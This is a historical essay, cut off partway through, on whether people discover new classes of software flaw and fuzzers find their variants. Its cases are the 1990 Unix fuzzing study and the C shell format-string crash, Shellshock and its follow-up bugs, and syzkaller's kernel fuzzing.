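# Human discovery of failure classes and automated discovery of their variants

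## What a failure class is, and the claim to be tested

A failure class is a kind of flaw that many systems can have, because they share its cause or because their builders relied on the same false assumption. In several well-known episodes in computer security, a person noticed a new kind of flaw and automated tools then found many more like it. The usual examples are Shellshock, a 2014 flaw in the Bash command shell; the bugs that the tool syzkaller has found in the Linux kernel since 2015; and the processor leaks that followed Spectre in 2018. The claim to be tested is that, in general, people discover new classes of failure and automated tools find the variants.

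The claim matters for AI because developers now use automated attackers to test their models. A test that finds no failures is fairly reassuring if these attackers can find unfamiliar classes of failure, but much less so if they can find only failures in classes people already know. Which of these is closer to the truth is partly a historical question, and it is hard to answer because it depends on what counts as a class and on who gets the credit when a person and a machine work together.

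### The terms

One example of a failure class comes from Win32k, the part of the Windows kernel that manages windows on the screen. Win32k sometimes stops in the middle of an operation and calls back into the user's program. The class is defined by a false assumption in some of its code, which is that the object it was working on would be unchanged when the call returned.

An instance is one concrete flaw in one system. CVE-2021-1732 is an instance of the Win32k class (CVE numbers are public catalogue numbers for disclosed vulnerabilities). During the callback, a malicious program could switch a field in the window's data from an ordinary address to an offset into kernel memory. Win32k did not check for the switch, so it read and wrote memory it should not have accessed.

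A variant is another instance of a known failure class, often one that survives the fix for the first instance. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) reports that Microsoft's patch for CVE-2021-1732 was incomplete and that attackers found a way around it, which became CVE-2022-21882. People also look for variants on purpose, which security researchers call variant analysis. Tielei Wang and Xinru Chi searched for flaws like one found in 2020 in the messaging code of Apple's kernel, and found a closely related flaw that attackers also used.

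Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures. Miller and colleagues coined the word in 1990 for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines it more generally as running a program on inputs drawn from a range at least partly outside the one it expects. Many fuzzers start from a seed, an example input that the tool then alters, for instance by flipping a few bytes in a valid PDF file. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the altered inputs that run code that no earlier input had run, and alters those again.

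An oracle is the rule that marks a run as a failure. Fuzzers traditionally count any run that ends in a fatal signal, such as a segmentation fault, as a failure. This rule is easy to apply but misses many failures. Manès and colleagues describe an overflow that overwrites a pointer with an address that happens to be valid. The program runs to the end and produces a wrong result, but the fuzzer reports no failure. A sanitizer is instrumentation that detects and reports such silent errors. AddressSanitizer, for instance, checks memory accesses against a map of valid memory and stops the program at an invalid one. It slows programs by 73% on average.

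Red-teaming is attacking a system on behalf of its owner or an evaluator to find its failures. For example, an AI company may pay testers to try to get its chatbot to give instructions it was trained to withhold.

### One finding at several levels

Whether a flaw belongs to a new class depends on how broadly one describes it. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, shows how much the answer can vary.

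The flaw sat in OpenSSL's code for "heartbeat" messages, with which one computer checks that another is still connected. The sender transmits a short payload and states its length, and the receiver sends the same payload back. A heartbeat record has one byte for its type, two for the stated length, then the payload, then at least 16 bytes of padding. The receiver should therefore have checked that

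1 + 2 + *p* + 16 ≤ *R*,

where *p* is the stated length of the payload and *R* the true length of the record that arrived. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* traces the flaw to the absence of this check. OpenSSL simply copied *p* bytes into its reply. A sender who transmitted one byte and claimed 60,000 got back that byte and whatever lay next to it in memory, which could include private keys.

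Whether Heartbleed was new depends on how broadly the failure class is defined. Attackers had exploited memory errors for decades. Buffer over-reads, which are reads past the end of the memory set aside for some data, were also already known. Their entry in MITRE's public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is *CWE-126*, which goes back to a submission of July 2006. But Heartbleed was new as an over-read in the parser for one protocol's heartbeat messages. If the class is defined that narrowly, the same missing check in another library would have been a variant of Heartbleed.

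The catalogue's names for these levels conflict with the ordinary use of the words. In MITRE's *CWE Glossary* the levels run from "pillar", the most abstract, through "class" and "base" to "variant", so a MITRE variant is a narrow type of weakness, not another example of a known one. The catalogue also doesn't give each flaw a single place. MITRE lists Heartbleed as an example under buffer over-read, while CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a browsable copy that links weaknesses to vulnerability records, has a Heartbleed record with two broader labels. One of them, out-of-bounds read, has 11,292 records attached to it, some of them probably duplicates. The problem predates the catalogue. *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (Bishop and Bailey, 1996) showed that each of three earlier classification schemes allowed the same flaw to be classified in more than one way.

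Anyone who scores a historical case therefore has to fix the level of abstraction first, using a rule that does not depend on who found what. Otherwise they can easily make human finds look new by describing them narrowly, and machine finds look old by describing them broadly. MITRE's definition of a base weakness suggests a workable rule, which is that the description should be abstract but detailed enough to suggest specific methods of detection and prevention. This fits the main reason for having classes, which Bishop and Bailey describe partly as detecting new instances. "Memory error" is too broad to guide a search, and "over-read in the heartbeat parser" is so narrow that almost every bug would be its own class. By this rule, Heartbleed is a variant, while Spectre has a much stronger claim to be a new class. Borderline cases still require judgement, but scorers have to make that judgement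 before they score the case.

### Four questions for each case

"Who discovered it?" is too coarse a question for work that people and machines share. Four narrower questions separate the contributions.

| Question | Answer that fits the claim | Answer that a full counterexample needs |
|---|---|---|
| Who met the first instance? | A person | A machine |
| Who defined what counts as failure? | A person with this class in mind | A machine, or a person whose rule was much broader than the class |
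| Who chose where to search? | A person who expected this class there | A machine, or a person with no such expectation |
| Who recognized that the instance was one of a class? | A person | A machine |

A case confirms the claim if a person encountered the first instance and recognized the class in it, whatever the tools did afterwards. A case also confirms the claim if a person predicted a class and wrote a detector for it, and a machine then found the first example. The fuzzer KameleonFuzz, which Manès and colleagues describe, has such a detector. It looks for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser, by comparing the resulting pages with patterns that people specified by hand. Nobody could write those patterns without already knowing the class. The crash rule contains no such knowledge, so a fuzzer that relies on it could in principle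 find something nobody had thought of.

A case is a partial counterexample if a machine runs into the first instance that way and a person then identifies the failure class. It is also a partial counterexample if a person reports one odd flaw and a machine states the assumption behind it and predicts where else that assumption fails. For a full counterexample, the machine must both run into the first instance and identify the class, without a detector or search area that someone had prepared for that class.

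The choice of search area deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. *Orion* (2025), a paper on automating the preparatory work of fuzzing, points out that fuzzing every interface of a large codebase is infeasible. Someone has to pick the interfaces, find code where an invalid state will produce a failure the fuzzer can observe, and supply the harness, the small program that connects the fuzzer to its target. A person who makes those choices well has often done a good part of the discovery. But the choice of target should reduce the machine's credit only if the person suspected a particular flaw there, not if they chose it because it was important or badly tested.

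Recognition is the hardest of the four for a machine. Fuzzers sort their crashes automatically, most often by the chain of function calls before the crash. For example, two crashes with the same last five calls go into one group. This works badly when the cause is far from the symptom, as when a program corrupts its memory in one place and crashes much later in unrelated code. The method assumes that similar crashes come from similar bugs, and Manès and colleagues knew of no direct test of that hypothesis. Even perfect sorting would only show how many bugs one program has, while recognizing a class means stating the cause in a form that applies to programs nobody has tested yet.

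### Why counting bugs does not settle the matter

Even if nearly all the failures machines find belong to known classes, that is weak evidence for the claim, because nearly all the failures people find belong to known classes too.

According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, most of the security flaws discovered each year are variants or instances of earlier patterns, and the discovery of a new class is uncommon. Stone's review for Google's Project Zero gives figures for one subset, the 58 "zero-days" of 2021, which are flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was available and that someone detected and disclosed. Of these, 39 were memory corruption, mostly of familiar kinds, including 17 in which a program used memory it had already freed. Only two of the 58 struck Stone as novel. One stood out for the sophistication of its exploit, but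 the underlying flaw was a classic integer overflow. The other escaped a security sandbox using only logic errors, which was unusual but hardly a new class. On a strict reading, none of the 58 belonged to a new class. However, attackers who hold a truly new kind of flaw may be the ones nobody detects, and Stone is clear that the undetected share is unknown.

Suppose that one flaw in a thousand belongs to a new class, and that machines are as good as people at finding such flaws. The chance that *n* machine finds include no new class is then 0.999ⁿ. For 300 finds that is 74%, so finding only variants would be almost no evidence that machines are worse at finding new classes. The chance falls to 5% only at about 3,000 finds. The rate of one in a thousand is invented and probably too high. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports 10,740 CVE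 disclosures for August 2026, which at that rate would include about eleven new classes.

Finding more bugs does not fix the method, because its arithmetic is valid only if each find is an independent draw from all existing flaws. Three thousand bugs from a fuzzer with a crash oracle are all drawn from the flaws that crash programs. CSET similarly says that AI-driven fuzzers can still find only specific types of vulnerability. A language model that reads source code is less constrained, since it does not need a fixed rule for what counts as a flaw, but someone usually still tells it which code to read.

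This also affects statistics on AI-found flaws. In its own count, the security vendor Securin found that memory corruption accounts for 50.1% of the weakness labels on AI-discovered CVEs, against 18.4% for all CVEs of 2026 (*Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*). The difference may reflect where people pointed the tools rather than an inability to find new kinds of flaw. Google's threat researchers, whose work Help Net Security summarizes, give the same explanation for the higher severity of AI-found flaws. A more basic problem is that the figure counts labels from an existing catalogue, so a flaw of a new class would get either the nearest old label or none.

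This biases the historical record. A class enters the record when someone names it, and until now people have done nearly all the naming. MITRE's entry for buffer over-reads is typical. Someone submitted it in 2006, and MITRE's own editors then revised it many times. If a fuzzer had found the first buffer over-read by crashing a program, it would have left a crash file, and whoever read the file and described the problem would have got the credit. Asking who recognized a class will therefore tend to favour the claim, even where a machine did most of the work of finding it. Machine finds are also hard to trace. Google's researchers note that CVE records have no standard tag for AI discovery, and cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws without requesting a CVE number.

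The best remedy is to look for dated machine output (a crash report, a log, a generated test case) that is older than the first human description of the class. Such output can show that a machine encountered the first instance, even if a person later named the class. Names can also give a machine too much credit, by making a new instance of a known class look like a new class. *The Standard*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported in *AI unearths critical 'Java4Shell' flaw in hours* that researchers had used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in Java. The flaw has its own name, but the newspaper describes it as an out-of-bounds memory write, which is one of the oldest failure classes.

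## 1990 to 2014: Format strings, Shellshock and what fuzzers found around them

Automated tools rarely produce an example of a failure class before a person has described it, but one did in the first fuzzing study. In the late 1980s, a random string crashed a Unix command shell through a kind of flaw that people recognized as a security problem only about ten years later. With Shellshock, a person found the first flaw and a fuzzer found related ones afterwards.

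### The first fuzzing study

*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989), published in *Communications of the ACM* in December 1990, grew out of an accident. One of the three researchers was working from home over a phone line during a storm, when rain put stray characters into the commands, and was surprised that this noise crashed basic system programs. To test this systematically, the researchers wrote fuzz, which produces random characters, and ptyjig, which feeds them to interactive programs such as text editors. A script ran each target and then looked for a core file, the memory dump Unix leaves when a program crashes. Only crashes and hangs, in which a program looped forever, counted as failures.

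The twelve kinds of random stream were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 characters long, with or without unprintable characters, and with or without the zero byte. The researchers tested 88 utilities on seven versions of Unix, although on one version they tested only the C shell. On the other six, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung. AIX, a commercially tested product from IBM, had the lowest rate, but the researchers still judged it as prone to these errors as the rest. According to *Classic Fuzz Testing* (2025), a course chapter that looks back on the studies, the original techniques still crashed 12% to 19% of command-line programs on Linux, macOS and FreeBSD in 2020.

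Most of the failures were, by the study's own account, of kinds that experienced programmers already knew. The most common was running past the end of an array. The Internet worm of 1988 had exploited gets(), an input function that cannot limit how much text it accepts, and the random streams crashed two network programs through the same function. The method also had a precedent. McVoy (2022) quotes Douglas McIlroy, who worked on the original Unix, as recalling that Dennis Ritchie once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in the main command directory. Many crashed, but nobody was surprised or felt compelled to fix them.

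In *Has this been discussed on-list?*, McIlroy (2022) himself pointed out an important difference: random inputs might find flaws besides buffer overflow. A very long line tests only for the flaw the tester has in mind, while random text isn't aimed at any particular flaw, and in the C shell it exposed one other than buffer overflow.

### The C shell crash

The C shell's history feature lets a user repeat the last command that began with certain letters by typing an exclamation mark and those letters. The random string was `!o%8f`. The shell found no earlier command starting with `o%8f`, so it composed the message `o%8f: Event not found.` and passed it to an error routine, which used it as the first argument of printf, C's standard formatting function.

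That first argument is a template, called a format string, in which a percent sign marks a place for printf to fill. `%8f` stands for a decimal number printed eight characters wide, which printf reads from a further argument. The shell supplied no such argument, so printf used whatever data was where the number should have been, and on VAX computers the shell crashed.

Random text easily reaches this kind of flaw. There are 95 printable characters, so any given pair, such as `%f`, should appear about 100,000/95² ≈ 11 times in a stream of 100,000 characters.

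Miller and colleagues then altered the string by hand to `!o%888888888f`, which specifies a number printed 888,888,888 characters wide. Most versions of the shell hung while printing the spaces. This was the only failure in the study that did not come from automatic testing. A person made a variant of a failure a machine had found, which reverses the order in the claim.

The paper describes the crash as one of its most interesting errors and diagnoses it correctly. Whoever wrote the error routine had assumed that every string passed to it would be safe to print. The paper also gives the right fix, which is to use a simple string-printing function instead of printf. But it files the crash under "interaction effects" and attributes it to an unusual combination of two parts of one program, plus some carelessness. None of its eight closing guidelines for programmers warns against using outside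 text as a template. The paper does describe input overflows as potential security holes, as the worm had shown, and an anonymous referee had suggested random testing as a way to find such holes, but it makes no such connection for the C shell crash.

Someone typing into a shell can already run any command, so they gain nothing by crashing it. An attacker can exploit the same mistake when the program accepts text from strangers and has privileges they lack.

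### Format strings become an attack class

*Control Data Formatting (Format Strings/Formatation)* compares format languages to little programming languages, so an attacker who supplies the output template is in effect running a program. Some of the template's instructions print data from the vulnerable software's memory. Another, `%n`, makes printf write a number to a memory address, and a careful attacker can use it to take control of the software.

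The sources differ slightly on when people understood this. *Format String Vulnerabilities* (2008) quotes the passage on the C shell, calls the problem a curiosity in 1990, and dates its recognition to 1999 or earlier. *Hack Proofing Your Network, Second Edition* treats an exploit against WU-FTPD, a widely used file-transfer server, as the first demonstration that attackers could use these bugs, which people had thought harmless. Kumar (2015), in *Format String Bug Exploration*, dates an attack matching this description to 2000. These accounts are compatible if some people saw the danger in 1999 and the exploit convinced everyone else. Either way, recognition came about a decade after the crash. Trail of Bits' *Fuzzing Like It's 1989* (2018), which ran the original tools on modern Ubuntu, calls the early fuzzing papers prescient about the flaws of the following decade. That is fair for overflows,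 but the 1990 paper contained evidence of the format string problem without a general warning about it.

Once people had stated the class, finding more examples became largely mechanical. As Linux Today explains, the typical culprit is a programmer who means to write `printf("%s", str)` and leaves out the `"%s"` to save a few keystrokes. In WU-FTPD 2.6.0, one such omission let a line of text from the network serve as a template. People reading code easily overlook the mistake, and ordinary testing misses it because many of these calls sit in error-handling code that seldom runs. Static analysis, which examines source code without running it, avoids both problems. A tool can treat everything that arrives from the network as untrusted and report each path by which it reaches a template. But the rule describes exactly this class, so anything the tool finds is a variant, as with KameleonFuzz's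 hand-written patterns.

The C shell crash is a partial counterexample to the claim. A machine produced the instance, and the rule that flagged it, a crash or a hang, had nothing to do with format strings. The researchers chose the utilities because people used them, not because they suspected this flaw. The class also passes the earlier test of abstraction, since "outside text must not reach the template" suggests a specific check.

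Some programmers had very likely seen stray percent signs garble their output before 1989, in which case the fuzzer did not find the first instance. But nobody seems to have recorded such a case as a flaw, and the fuzzer's random string can at least be dated. The fuzzer did not identify the class of flaw, and neither did the people who read its output, even though they had the cause correctly worked out in front of them.

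### How bash came to run data as commands

The Shellshock flaw dates from the same period as the report on the C shell. Brian Fox, then the lead developer of Bash, introduced it on 5 August 1989 and released it in version 1.03 about four weeks later (Wheeler, 2014, *Shellshock*). Many early reports gave 1992, but *Shellshock timeline* (Chazelas, 2014) cites the change log and a Usenet discussion that establish the 1989 date.

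The flaw came with a convenience. Bash users can define functions, which are named sequences of commands, and Fox wanted one bash to be able to pass its functions to another bash that it starts. Unix programs hand down settings through environment variables, which are pieces of text in the form name=value. Bash therefore wrote the function out as text. A function `zzz` that does nothing becomes a variable `zzz` with the value `() { :; }`. When the new bash starts, it reads the functions back in three steps:

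1. It looks through all its environment variables for values that begin with the four characters `() {`.
2. It replaces the equals sign with a space, which turns `zzz=() { :; }` into an ordinary function definition, `zzz () { :; }`.
3. It passes the whole string to the interpreter that runs any other bash code.

The mistake is in the third step. The interpreter processes all the text it is given, so it continues past the brace that closes the function. If the value is `() { :;}; echo test`, bash defines the function and then runs `echo test`.

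In *A3 Mitigation of Shellshock Vulnerability*, Paulos, Benyo and colleagues traced a live attack that they ran against a web server. Their request's User-Agent field, which normally identifies the browser, held a dummy function followed by a command to copy a password file. In the trace, the routine that sets up bash's variables passes a string beginning `HTTP_USER_AGENT () {` to the general parse-and-execute routine. A few calls later, bash tries to start a new process for the attacker's command.

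Web servers were vulnerable because of CGI, a convention by which a server hands each request to a separate program and copies the request's fields into environment variables. If the program is a bash script, or starts bash for some small task, anyone on the internet can send text to the import code without a password. Wheeler lists other routes, including restricted logins over ssh (the standard tool for remote access) and the software a computer uses to obtain its network address. Debian and Ubuntu systems were somewhat safer because their scripts use a smaller shell by default.

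The feature is older than the web. In 1989 the text in environment variables normally came from the user or the user's own programs, and later designs put text from strangers there. Similarly, a format string fault that hardly mattered at a user's own terminal became serious in a network server.

### How Chazelas found it

Stéphane Chazelas found Shellshock on the morning of 12 September 2014 and reported it that afternoon. His answer to *how was the shellshock bash vulnerability found* (Chazelas, 2014) describes a train of thought about software behaviour that struck him as dangerous. He had not read bash's source code or seen anyone exploit the flaw.

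The discovery grew out of a flaw he had reported in July in the way a standard C library handles language settings. Many ssh servers accept any environment variable whose name starts with `LC_`, so that users can keep their own language settings on a remote machine. Combined with this rule and two risky behaviors of bash, the flaw let users with limited access break into servers that store source code. He wondered whether bash had more problems of this sort, and vaguely remembered that it exported functions through variables with names like `myfunction()`.

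He nearly dropped the idea because the worst outcome he could see was an attacker redefining a command called `LC_something`, and no such command exists. Then he wondered how bash read the functions back in. In a 2014 message headed *Stéphane Chazelas*, he recalls thinking that bash might well do it in the simplest way, and that this would be a big security hole.

He tested this by putting an extra command in the name of a variable, and bash ran it. He had misremembered the naming scheme, but that no longer mattered, because a second test with the extra command in the value also worked. This was far worse, since any variable could carry an attack. He confirmed that the attack worked through a web server and wrote his report.

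Chazelas did this without a tool, but it resembles variant analysis because he started from a flaw he already knew and asked what else the same arrangement might allow.

### The fixes and the follow-up bugs

The developers kept the flaw secret for twelve days while they prepared a fix. On 24 September 2014, shortly after 14:00 UTC, they announced it as CVE-2014-6271 and released a patch that made bash stop at the end of the function definition.

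About two and a half hours later, Florian Weimer of Red Hat posted a warning, which Wheeler reproduces in his timeline. Weimer wrote that a patched bash still passed text from the network to its parser, the component that works out the structure of commands. The parser was large, nobody had built it to withstand hostile input, and any bug in it could cause another critical flaw. Tavis Ormandy at Google reported the first parser bug after the warning, less than five hours later.

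Ormandy's bug, CVE-2014-7169, uses the `>` sign, which tells a shell to write output to the file whose name follows. If the variable's value ends just after that sign, the parser reads past the end of the value and takes the file name from the command that bash was supposed to run. If that command is `echo`, bash creates an empty file called "echo" instead of running it. To run code this way, an attacker also needs some influence over the command, which limits the damage.

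Three of the five follow-up bugs appear to have been found by hand, since the accounts of them describe people experimenting with the parser and mention no tool. A fuzzer found the other two.

| Bug | Who found it | What goes wrong | Official patch for bash 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2014-6271 | Chazelas, by reasoning and a test | Bash runs commands that follow a function definition | No. 25, 24 September |
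| CVE-2014-7169 | Ormandy, apparently by hand | An unfinished redirection takes in part of the real command | No. 26, 26 September |
| CVE-2014-7186 | Todd Sabin and Weimer independently, apparently by hand | Too many redirections overflow a fixed-size array | No. 28, 1 October |
| CVE-2014-7187 | Weimer, apparently by hand | Deeply nested loops cause an off-by-one memory error | No. 28, 1 October |
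| CVE-2014-6277 | Michal Zalewski, with a fuzzer | Bash uses a pointer that it never set | No. 29, 2 October |
| CVE-2014-6278 | Michal Zalewski, with a fuzzer | Bash again runs commands that follow a function definition | No. 30, 5 October |

The fuzzer was american fuzzy lop, a coverage-guided tool that Zalewski had written. Zalewski (2014) reports in *the other bash RCEs (CVE-2014-6277 and CVE-2014-6278)* that he gave it one seed, the minimal function definition `() { foo() { foo; }; >bar; }`, and let it run for a couple of hours on a single processor core. A small wrapper put each generated text into an environment variable and started bash. The tool contained no description of shell syntax, but it built up about 1,000 distinct test cases from that seed. At first it found only bugs that people had already reported, and it found the two new ones later.

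CVE-2014-6277 was the sort of bug fuzzers usually find. Bash never set one field in a data structure, later used that field as a memory address, and crashed. CVE-2014-6278 was more dangerous, and harder to notice because it did not have to crash bash. Nested substitutions inside a redirection leave the parser in the wrong state, and it then runs whatever comes next. Ullrich (2014), in *Shellshock*, considered CVE-2014-6278 closer to the original flaw, because in both the parser gets the end of the function definition wrong.

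The seed partly made up for the missing crash, because the text `>bar` creates a file if bash executes it. Bash should execute nothing when it is only reading in a function, so a new file in the working directory indicates a fault. *shellshock fuzz*, a later set of instructions for repeating the experiment, recommends watching for such files and matching their creation times with the fuzzer's saved inputs. In *Healing the bash fork*, Zalewski (2014) lists three signs of failure: a new file, a new process or a crash. He does not say which one revealed CVE-2014-6278, but if bash did not crash, it must have been a new file or a new process. In either case, a person who had just learned that bash could run code from its environment supplied the relevant oracle.

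### Closing the route

Weimer's patch of 25 September, which the bash developers adopted two days later as patch 27, changed which variables reach the parser but did not fix the parser's bugs. Bash now imports a function only from a variable whose name begins with `BASH_FUNC_` and ends in a fixed suffix. Someone who sends a web request controls the contents of certain variables, but the server chooses their names, such as `HTTP_USER_AGENT`, so text from the request no longer reaches the parser. The patch does not stop an attacker who can choose variable names freely, but Wheeler explains that such an attacker could already take over the program through other variables, such as `PATH`, which tells the system where to look for commands.

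In the thread *more bash parser bugs (CVE-2014-6277, CVE-2014-6278)*, Böck (2014) showed on 1 October that CVE-2014-6277 still crashed a fully patched bash if a user typed the faulty function in directly, though he thought the bug was probably no longer exploitable. Zalewski (2014) complained in the same thread that a popular test script ignored Weimer's patch and so reported problems that posed no security risk. NetBSD and FreeBSD went further than Weimer and disabled automatic function import altogether.

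In the same weeks, the A3 system of Paulos and colleagues produced an automated repair. It replayed a single attack, found a system call it could block in about two minutes, and wrote a change to bash's source code in another minute and a half. The change stops that attack by disabling the call through which bash had started the attacker's command, but Paulos and colleagues did not claim that it was the right fix. An attack that did not start an external command, such as one that overwrote a file through a redirection, would not need that call. A3 had traced the symptom of one attack, while Weimer had identified the assumption behind all six bugs, that nobody hostile could supply text to the parser.

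### Could a fuzzer have found the original flaw?

Zalewski thought manual audits or fuzzing would have had a good chance of spotting it, and his own run supports that view. It reproduced three of the four bugs that others had reported before him. Two were Ormandy's bug and the array overflow. He does not identify the third, which could be the nested-loop bug or Chazelas's original.

The automated methods of 2014 were poorly suited to finding the flaw itself. Portcullis Labs' *CVE-2014-6271 (Shellshock)* (2014) points out that it involves no memory corruption, so neither the crash rule nor a memory sanitizer would have reported it. Program verification was no better suited. TrustInSoft's *Bash bug* (2014) contrasts the flaw with Heartbleed, which a tool could recognize as an error without any statement of what OpenSSL was meant to do. With Shellshock, bash read a command and ran it, as a shell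 is meant to, so identifying the failure requires a rule about where commands may come from. John Regehr, who published the A3 report on his blog, remarked that Heartbleed had prompted many posts on how static analysis could have caught it, but Shellshock had prompted none.

Such a rule is easy to write once someone sees the need for it. The Fuzzing Project describes the same trick for arithmetic errors in encryption libraries. The tester computes a square in two ways and makes the program crash if the results differ, so american fuzzy lop detects the error like any other crash. For bash, the corresponding rule is that reading the environment must not create files or start processes. This rule makes sense only for input that arrives through the environment, because random scripts fed to bash can normally do both. The 1990 study supplied its random text as ordinary input, and its proposed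 extensions covered network services and command-line arguments but not environment variables.

A search without Zalewski's seed was slow but feasible, while a seeded search took hours. An unseeded fuzzer has to produce `() {` at the very start of a value. With random printable characters, the chance is 1 in 95⁴, or about 1 in 81 million. At an assumed 100 runs a second, that takes a little over nine days on average, and the fuzzer then still needs to produce a complete function followed by a working command. Coverage guidance shortens the search if the program checks the prefix one character at a time, because each correct character leads to new code. If the program compares all four at once, guidance doesn't help until all four are correct.

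Nobody had a reason to run either. Zalewski had written a great deal of bash code, but on the day of the announcement he admitted that he had never realized exported functions existed, so even the person best equipped to fuzz the feature could not have supplied the seed. He later wrote that someone with a background in Unix security could have worked out the problem just by reading a book on bash that mentioned the feature. A participant on a bash mailing list asked whether human-directed combinatorial testing, which tries out systematic combinations of inputs, might have caught the bug. Brady (2014), in *Testing for Shellshock ... combinatorics and latest(Shellshock) Bash Vulnerability*, replied that this sounded like the way Zalewski had found CVE-2014-6278. Zalewski had found it that way, but by then everyone knew which feature to test.

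So a fuzzer of the time could have found Shellshock, given a suitable harness and oracle. If someone had routinely fuzzed all of bash's inputs and flagged any unexpected file or process, finding Shellshock this way would have been a partial counterexample, much like the C shell crash. In practice, choosing that harness and oracle required almost the same suspicion that led Chazelas to the flaw without a fuzzer.

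### The four questions applied

| Question | C shell crash | Shellshock |
|---|---|---|
| Who met the first instance? | A machine, as far as the record shows | A person (Chazelas) |
| Who defined what counts as failure? | People, with a rule much broader than the class | A person; for the fuzzing run, a person who already knew the flaw |
| Who chose where to search? | People, with no suspicion of this flaw | A person who suspected bash's use of the environment |
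| Who recognized that the instance was one of a class? | People, about ten years later | People (Weimer, within hours of the announcement) |

Shellshock fits the claim that people discover classes of failure and automated tools find their variants, but it is a weaker example than its reputation suggests. After the original bug, people found three more and the fuzzer found two, only one of which was of the same kind as the original. The fuzzer also reproduced three of the earlier bugs on its own, so it reached five of the six in a couple of hours.

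The answers also depend on how the class is defined. If it is code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's data as code, then the class was known before 2014. Wheeler lists several older examples, including attacks on databases and web pages, and Chazelas found a striking variant. If the class is "hostile text reaches bash's parser through the environment", then it was new and Weimer was the first to state it publicly, but it covers only one program. Under that definition the six bugs share a route and a false assumption, although three of them, taken singly, are ordinary memory errors. People looked for the same fault elsewhere and found odd behaviour in the Windows command shell, but Wheeler knew of no direct exploit for it.

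## 2015 onward: Kernel fuzzing with syzkaller

Syzkaller, a coverage-guided fuzzer for operating-system kernels, appeared in 2015. Zalewski fuzzed one feature of bash for a couple of hours, whereas Google has run syzkaller on the Linux kernel continuously since 2017. By late 2025 it had produced more than 13,500 bug reports. If a fuzzer left running long enough tends to hit a class of flaw that nobody has described, as one did in the C shell, syzkaller should have done so. No clear case is known, although one group of filesystem crashes deserves a closer look.

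### From a description to a test program

Programs use system calls to ask the kernel to do things such as open a file or send data over a network. A kernel fuzzer makes these calls with odd arguments and watches for the kernel to fail. Older kernel fuzzers, such as Trinity, made random calls with random arguments of roughly the right type. Vyukov (2016), syzkaller's original developer, explains in the talk *Syzkaller* that these fuzzers tended to find shallow bugs and often left no way to reproduce them.

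Kernel fuzzing is difficult partly because many system calls only work after other calls. To read a file, for example, a program needs a file descriptor, which is a number the kernel returns when the program opens the file. A random number is rarely a valid descriptor. Syzkaller's developers therefore describe how each call works, and the fuzzer builds its test programs from these descriptions. *Syscall descriptions*, in syzkaller's documentation, has a small example with three calls.

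| Description, written by a person | Line of a generated program | What the line does |
|---|---|---|
| `open(file filename, flags flags[open_flags], mode flags[open_mode]) fd` | `r0 = open(&(0x7f0000000000)="./file0", 0x3, 0x9)` | Opens the file `file0` and keeps the descriptor as `r0` |
| `read(fd fd, buf buffer[out], count len[buf])` | `read(r0, &(0x7f0000000000), 42)` | Asks for 42 bytes from that file and gives the memory address where they should go |
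| `close(fd fd)` | `close(r0)` | Closes the file |

In the description, each argument has a name followed by a type. The `fd` at the end of the first line means that `open` returns a file descriptor, so the fuzzer can put an `open` before a `read` and pass the descriptor to it. `len[buf]` ties the number of bytes to the size of the buffer. `flags[open_flags]` refers to a list of permitted values, which the fuzzer can also combine. The 0x3 in the generated program combines "write only" (1) with "read and write" (2), which few ordinary programs would request.

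Types can be much narrower than this. The call that pauses a CD drive, for example, takes a descriptor that came from opening a CD drive, so syzkaller normally puts the call that opens the drive first.

Anyone who wants syzkaller to test a new part of the kernel first has to study its interface and describe its calls, sometimes from the source code alone. By November 2016, descriptions covered more than 1,200 calls, and Vyukov was already warning that a small group could not describe all the kernel's calls. In December 2025, the documentation still stated that people wrote every description by hand.

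These descriptions contain less foreknowledge than Zalewski's seed did. Syzkaller's developers ask contributors to list only the official values for each argument and to leave out bad ones, such as −1, because the fuzzer can produce those by itself. A description therefore records correct use, and someone can write one for a filesystem without suspecting any particular flaw in it. In terms of the four questions, most of the credit for the search still goes to the machine.

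### Coverage and crashes

Syzkaller starts with an empty collection of programs, called the corpus, and repeats a short cycle:

1. It generates a new program from the descriptions, or alters one from the corpus.
2. It runs the program and records which kernel code each call executes.
3. If a call reaches code that the same call had not reached before, it shortens the program as far as it can and adds it to the corpus.

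The compiler records coverage by inserting a function call into every branch-free stretch of kernel code. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *kcov* page, this leaves out code that handles interrupts and parts such as the scheduler and locking, whose behaviour does not depend only on the system calls. The kernel can also report the values it compares, so syzkaller can copy an expected value into its next input. This helps with checks like bash's comparison of the first four characters, which a fuzzer would otherwise have to guess all at once.

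One syzkaller feature does target timing errors specifically. It can run neighbouring calls at the same time to provoke them, and Vyukov reports that this finds many. The feature's developers clearly expected such errors.

*Syzbot* (Nogikh, 2023) explains that the kernel detects its own bugs, and syzkaller only puts it under stress and reads the error messages from its console. The oracle, which determines what counts as a failure, is therefore whatever set of checks kernel developers have built in.

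Syzbot builds current versions of the kernel, runs syzkaller on them, groups the crashes and emails the developers responsible. In 2023 it ran 25 copies of syzkaller on about 150 to 200 virtual machines. For each bug, it tries to produce a small program that reproduces the crash. If it succeeds, it searches the kernel's history for the change that introduced the bug. According to syzkaller's documentation, this search checks only whether the kernel crashes, not how, because a single bug can show up in more than 50 different ways. This variety also makes automatic grouping of crashes less reliable.

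People still decide whether a finding counts as a bug. Nogikh describes a dispute over findings that kernel developers do not regard as bugs. The compromise was to list them on syzbot's website without emailing anyone.

### Sanitizers for known classes

KASAN, the kernel's counterpart of AddressSanitizer, has been in Linux since 2015. It reports invalid memory accesses, such as the kernel using memory it has already freed. People had therefore described this class of bug, and written a detector for ordinary programs, before the kernel had one.

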